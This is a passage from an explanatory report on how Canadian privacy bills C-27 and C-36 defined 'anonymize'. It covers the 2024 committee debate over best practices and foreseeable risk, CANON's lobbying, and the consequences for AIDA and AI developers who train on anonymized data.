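Therrien thought Parliament could keep AIDA if it added some principles. He described the text as "brief, even skeletal", but considered this defensible for a technology that was changing quickly. He warned against regulating it too precisely too soon. But he wanted the statute itself to recognize fundamental rights, including privacy, in the development and use of AI systems, and he did not think industry self-regulation would be enough on its own.

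A later witness said in House of Commons evidence that AIDA's definition of artificial intelligence risked being too broad, and that the minister's proposed replacement departed from the OECD wording it was meant to follow. The definition is hard to leave to regulations because it determines who has to follow them. A campaign document from OpenMedia, a digital rights group, relays the Assembly of First Nations' concerns about the lack of an independent AI commissioner and AIDA's exemption for defence and intelligence agencies, which echoes Fraser's complaint about government.

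The dispute over "anonymize" could also have affected AIDA, although Kardash did not make this argument at the hearing. AIDA's rule on anonymized data, section 6(a), used the same term, and a court would probably have given it the same meaning in both statutes because they were part of one bill. On a literal reading of the CPPA's definition, almost no dataset would have counted as anonymized, so section 6(a) would have applied to very little, and an AI developer's data about people would have stayed under the CPPA.

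CANON's definition would have moved more datasets out of the CPPA and under section 6(a). If a developer had trained a model on the shop's file with 11 matching rows, under controls strict enough to satisfy CANON's test, the CPPA would not have covered the file. Section 6(a) would still have required the developer to establish measures on how the file was anonymized. This requirement would have partly answered the objection that nobody checks data once it leaves privacy law.

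The rest of AIDA would have added little protection for Roy's privacy. In the version that the law firm DWW (2023) annotated with the proposed amendments, AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, damage to property or economic loss. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that this definition would not require companies to reduce privacy risks. Fraser's proposal to remove research and development might also have stopped section 6(a) from applying when developers train their models. A company that used the same file for ordinary market research, without an AI system, would not have had to take any such measures.

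## What became of his proposals

The committee reached the definition of "anonymize" in April 2024, about six months after Kardash testified. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party had moved NDP-2, an amendment that deleted only the phrase "in accordance with generally accepted best practices" from the definition. The government planned to move G-2, which kept that phrase and added the test of reasonably foreseeable risk. CANON had asked for that combination. The two amendments changed the same lines of the bill, so adopting NDP-2 would have blocked G-2, as the chair reminded members (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #118 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

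NDP-2 alone would have moved the bill further from what Kardash wanted. The definition would still have allowed no risk of identification, and NDP-2 would have removed the words that might have led a court to accept a very low risk.

### The argument over best practices

Masse took his amendment from Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner. In an April 2023 submission, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) objected that the bill did not explain what the best practices were or what would make them "generally accepted". Dufresne feared that organizations would rely on techniques "promoted by certain experts or groups" that were too weak for a particular dataset. He accepted that businesses might find a high threshold hard to meet, but said his office could help by issuing guidance and approving codes of practice.

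Department of Industry officials defended the phrase on 15 April. They argued that without it, the definition would set a goal but no method, and each company could choose its own technique. Samir Chhabra, a director general in the department, said that anonymization relies on algorithms that new mathematics and faster computers can defeat. A company that anonymized a file eight or ten years ago and then ignored it would no longer be following best practices, and the Commissioner could hold that against it. An official also quoted CANON's view that the phrase would "help future-proof the definition".

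The officials had the better reading of the text. The bill required an organization to follow best practices and also to make identification impossible, so deleting the first requirement did not make the definition stricter. Dufresne was concerned that a company might use the phrase to argue that meeting an industry standard was enough, even if someone could still find Anne Roy in its file.

Ryan Williams, a Conservative, supported the deletion with two examples, according to the committee's transcript. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its recommendations and released a set of supposedly anonymous film ratings. Two researchers identified some of the users by matching the ratings with public data from the film site IMDb. His other example was Ontario's health ministry, which he said had given researchers poorly anonymized records in 2011, exposing thousands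 of people's medical information.

These cases show that organizations can be too confident about their data, but they don't settle whether the phrase should stay. Netflix's file would have failed the bill's definition with or without the phrase, because researchers did identify people. The case is more useful for testing CANON's proposal. In 2006, Netflix might have argued that nobody could reasonably foresee the match with IMDb. A company that released similar data today could hardly argue that, because the Netflix case is well known.

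One member asked the officials whether any technique could guarantee that no one would be identified. An official said it depended on the case and that he could not really comment. The member replied that no such technique existed, citing his past work and what experts had told the committee. Kardash had argued from the same premise, but the member used it to ask who would decide how much risk was acceptable.

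### Objections to CANON

Several committee members did not want CANON to set the anonymization standard. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, said he had met a number of CANON's members, and listed the five biggest banks, Rogers, Telus, Loblaws, Sun Life and Microsoft, along with public bodies such as Statistics Canada and Health Canada. He said the large companies opposed a tight definition because it would restrict them. He wanted the Privacy Commissioner to set the standard, and was reluctant to let outside groups water it down to "almost impossible but maybe possible".

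Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois called CANON a lobby group and "a collection of companies", according to openparliament.ca. Masse read out a list of companies he said were on its board. A member who wanted to keep the phrase suggested that CANON might have more experience with anonymization than the Commissioner.

Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, asked why officials had apparently met CANON about ten times. An official confirmed the meetings but not the number, and said he accepted every request to discuss the bill. Earlier in the debate a member had given the same figure for the Canadian Marketing Association, which also wanted to keep the phrase, so Généreux may have confused the two.

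CANON's interest was a good reason to be wary of the best-practices phrase in particular. As a network of large data holders, CANON would have had some influence over which practices became "generally accepted", and its members would then have relied on those practices. Perkins's worry also looks more reasonable after the Commissioner's 2026 finding against Loblaw, one of the companies Perkins had named. But the objection is weaker against the foreseeable-risk test, because a regulator or a court would apply it and Quebec had already adopted similar wording.

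Officials also defended the phrase by pointing to Quebec's Law 25, which uses it. Garon replied that the comparison was "absolutely false" because companies in Quebec must also follow criteria that the government sets by regulation, and Bill C-27 gave Ottawa no such power. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, thought this was a good point and offered to have regulations define the best practices, which would have answered the complaint that industry would write its own rules. Masse still objected because the change would have moved the decision from Parliament to people he considered less independent.

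### The vote

The test of foreseeable risk received less attention, although it was the change Kardash had come to ask for. Mark Schaan, the senior official present, said that PIPEDA already used "reasonably foreseeable" almost 50 times and that regulators and courts knew how to interpret it. He warned that leaving it out could discourage companies from anonymizing data.

Turnbull asked whether the words made the standard stricter for companies, and Schaan said that both phrases did. He argued that a company could no longer just claim that its data was anonymous. The words would have that effect in a definition with no standard, but Bill C-27 already required that nobody could be identified by any means. Kardash had asked for the words because he considered that requirement too strict. Perkins noticed the difference and suggested to Schaan that the government wanted identification to be "almost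 impossible" rather than impossible.

The committee suspended its meeting for 12 minutes while the parties negotiated. When members returned, Turnbull announced that they would delete the best-practices phrase but add language on reasonably foreseeable risk (openparliament.ca). Masse still wanted to check the wording, so the committee did not vote on it that day. Members set NDP-2 aside by unanimous consent (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Minutes of Proceedings*, 2024).

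On 17 April, Turnbull moved to amend NDP-2 by inserting "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances". Masse accepted the change because he had confirmation that the Privacy Commissioner could "work with this", according to the transcript (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2024). Members adopted Turnbull's change and then the amended NDP-2. The committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for that day give no count for either vote, although they list the names for two other votes that evening, both 11 to 0.

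The definition now included Kardash's phrase but left out the reference to best practices, which CANON had wanted to keep. The Commissioner had also compromised. In return for that removal, he had accepted a looser test of the result than his own proposal, which had kept the words "no individual".

### The end of Bill C-27

The amended definition never left the committee. On 22 May 2024, members were still working on the definitions in clause 2 and debating what counted as "sensitive" information, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #124 for Industry, Science and Technology*. They had not finished reviewing Bill C-27 when the Governor General prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025. The bill died because prorogation ended the session before it had passed. The committee's amendments therefore had no legal effect, and PIPEDA remained in force.

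### The definition in Bill C-36

Evan Solomon, the federal minister responsible for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes it as the third attempt in six years to reform the private-sector privacy law. The bill would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which largely follows the CPPA.

The official text of *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines anonymizing personal information as modifying it "irreversibly and permanently" so that there is "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" that someone can be identified from it. The definition does not mention best practices. It matches, word for word, the definition Bill C-27 would have had after the vote of 17 April 2024. It keeps the word "irreversibly", despite El Emam's testimony on that point.

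The law firm WeirFoulds calls this a shift to a "risk-based standard" and ranks it as the bill's most significant change to definitions. Torys (2026), another law firm, says the new standard aligns with existing rules in Quebec and in Ontario's public sector.

*The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), a client guide from Kardash's firm, Osler, says that the new definition brings the term into line with laws across Canada and in some other countries. This is close to what he told the committee in 2023. Kardash is listed first among the guide's contributors, who also include Éloïse Gratton. She shared his objection at the hearing and now chairs Osler's privacy group with him. The guide is not a statement by CANON.

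Bill C-36's definition only partly matches Quebec's. Law 25 requires best practices and compliance with regulatory criteria, while Bill C-36's definition includes neither. Quebec's test must also be met "at all times". During the 2024 debate, a member asked what would happen if new technology made anonymized data identifiable again. An official replied that the best-practices requirement covered this, because data whose anonymization no longer met current standards would become personal information again.

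Suppose the medical supply shop anonymizes its customer file under Bill C-36, and ten years later a new public database makes it easy to identify Roy in that file. The Commission could say that the file is again information about an identifiable person, so the law applies. The shop could answer that it met the definition when it altered the file. The Commission's reading seems better, since the law is meant to protect people who can be identified. Adding Quebec's "at all times" would remove the doubt.

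### Whether CANON influenced the wording

CANON had access to the officials who drafted Bill C-27, and at least one of them relied on its submission. G-2 also contained both parts of the definition CANON wanted. This makes it plausible that the network influenced the government's position.

The official who quoted CANON was defending the best-practices phrase, which the committee removed. To explain why the government wanted "reasonably foreseeable", Schaan cited academics, privacy researchers and the phrase's long use in law. Quebec had adopted similar words in 2021, and Barry Sookman and Gratton had asked for some standard of reasonableness in the federal definition. An official told Généreux that an amendment did not necessarily result from a meeting at which a group had recommended it.

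CANON was one of several groups and experts seeking similar changes. The debate doesn't show whether the government would have chosen different words without CANON. The Privacy Commissioner's support secured the committee's compromise, because Masse had made his agreement conditional on it.

### His other positions

Bill C-36 went against Kardash on most of the other subjects he discussed, as the table shows.

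| Subject | Kardash's position | Bill C-27 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "anonymize" | Add foreseeable risk and keep best practices | Best practices only; the committee replaced them with foreseeable risk | Foreseeable risk only |
| Socially beneficial purposes (clause 39) | Keep the exception to consent, with more safeguards | Exception without those safeguards | No such exception |
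| Tribunal | In favour | Included | Not included |
| Minors | No need to define a child | No definition; the committee added one, under 18 | A child is anyone under 18 |
| Political parties | Bring them under privacy law | Not covered | Still no comprehensive coverage |

According to Osler, the government removed both the exception for statistics, study and research and the exception for socially beneficial purposes. The shop could no longer rely on either to send its de-identified records to a hospital without consent. It might try the exception for legitimate interests, which Bill C-36 extends to disclosures, but that exception has strict conditions. Otherwise, it could anonymize the records first.

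This makes the definition of "anonymize" more important than it was in Bill C-27. If the shop anonymizes the file, Bill C-36 does not apply to it, so the law requires neither the notice nor the contract that CANON had proposed for clause 39. Bill C-36 includes the looser definition Kardash wanted but not the safeguards he had proposed for sharing less protected data.

Instead of the tribunal, Bill C-36 relies on a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The cabinet would appoint its three to five members. One of them, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate companies and could impose penalties up to the same maximum as in Bill C-27. Other members would review a contested penalty, and a company could then appeal to the Federal Court. This gives Kardash some of the procedural fairness he wanted, because the person who investigates a company cannot sit on the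 review. A tribunal would have provided more separation, since the investigator and reviewers belong to the same small commission.

Bill C-36 would also change how the 2024 compromise works in practice. Masse and Perkins wanted to remove the best-practices phrase partly so that the Privacy Commissioner, an independent agent of Parliament, would guide companies on anonymization. The bill would give that job to the new Commission, which is not an agent of Parliament and, as Osler notes, reports through a minister. Masse's worry about giving the decision to someone less independent would apply to the Commission too.

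The committee had already departed from Kardash's view on minors. Brad Vis, a Conservative, proposed a definition of "minor" and raised its age limit from 14, which several industry groups preferred, to 18. The committee adopted it by 10 votes to 1 on 29 April 2024. Bill C-36 uses the same age but replaces "minor" with "child". A 16-year-old could still exercise the law's rights personally if capable of doing so, and otherwise a parent could act for them. The bill also classes a child's information as sensitive, as Bill C-27 did for minors.

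The CCLA, a civil liberties group, argues that the bill's heightened protection for children and right of deletion mostly restate what federal privacy law has required for more than 25 years. However, the fixed age is new in the federal statute, and companies can use it to determine which customers count as children in every province.

Bill C-36 has no successor to AIDA either, as a law firm's article on Mondaq points out. Its privacy rules still require companies to explain some automated decisions, but nothing replaces section 6(a) of AIDA, which would have required measures on anonymization. A developer who trained a model on the shop's anonymized file would have no such duty under Bill C-36. If the developer kept the file in de-identified form instead, the privacy law would still apply. Torys suggests that companies training AI models may be reassured that the government sees a business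 use for de-identified data, since anonymization can make the models less effective.

Parliament had not begun second reading debate on Bill C-36 as of 25 August 2026, according to the official record of the bill's progress, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). A committee would still have to study the bill before it could become law, and members could change the definition again.
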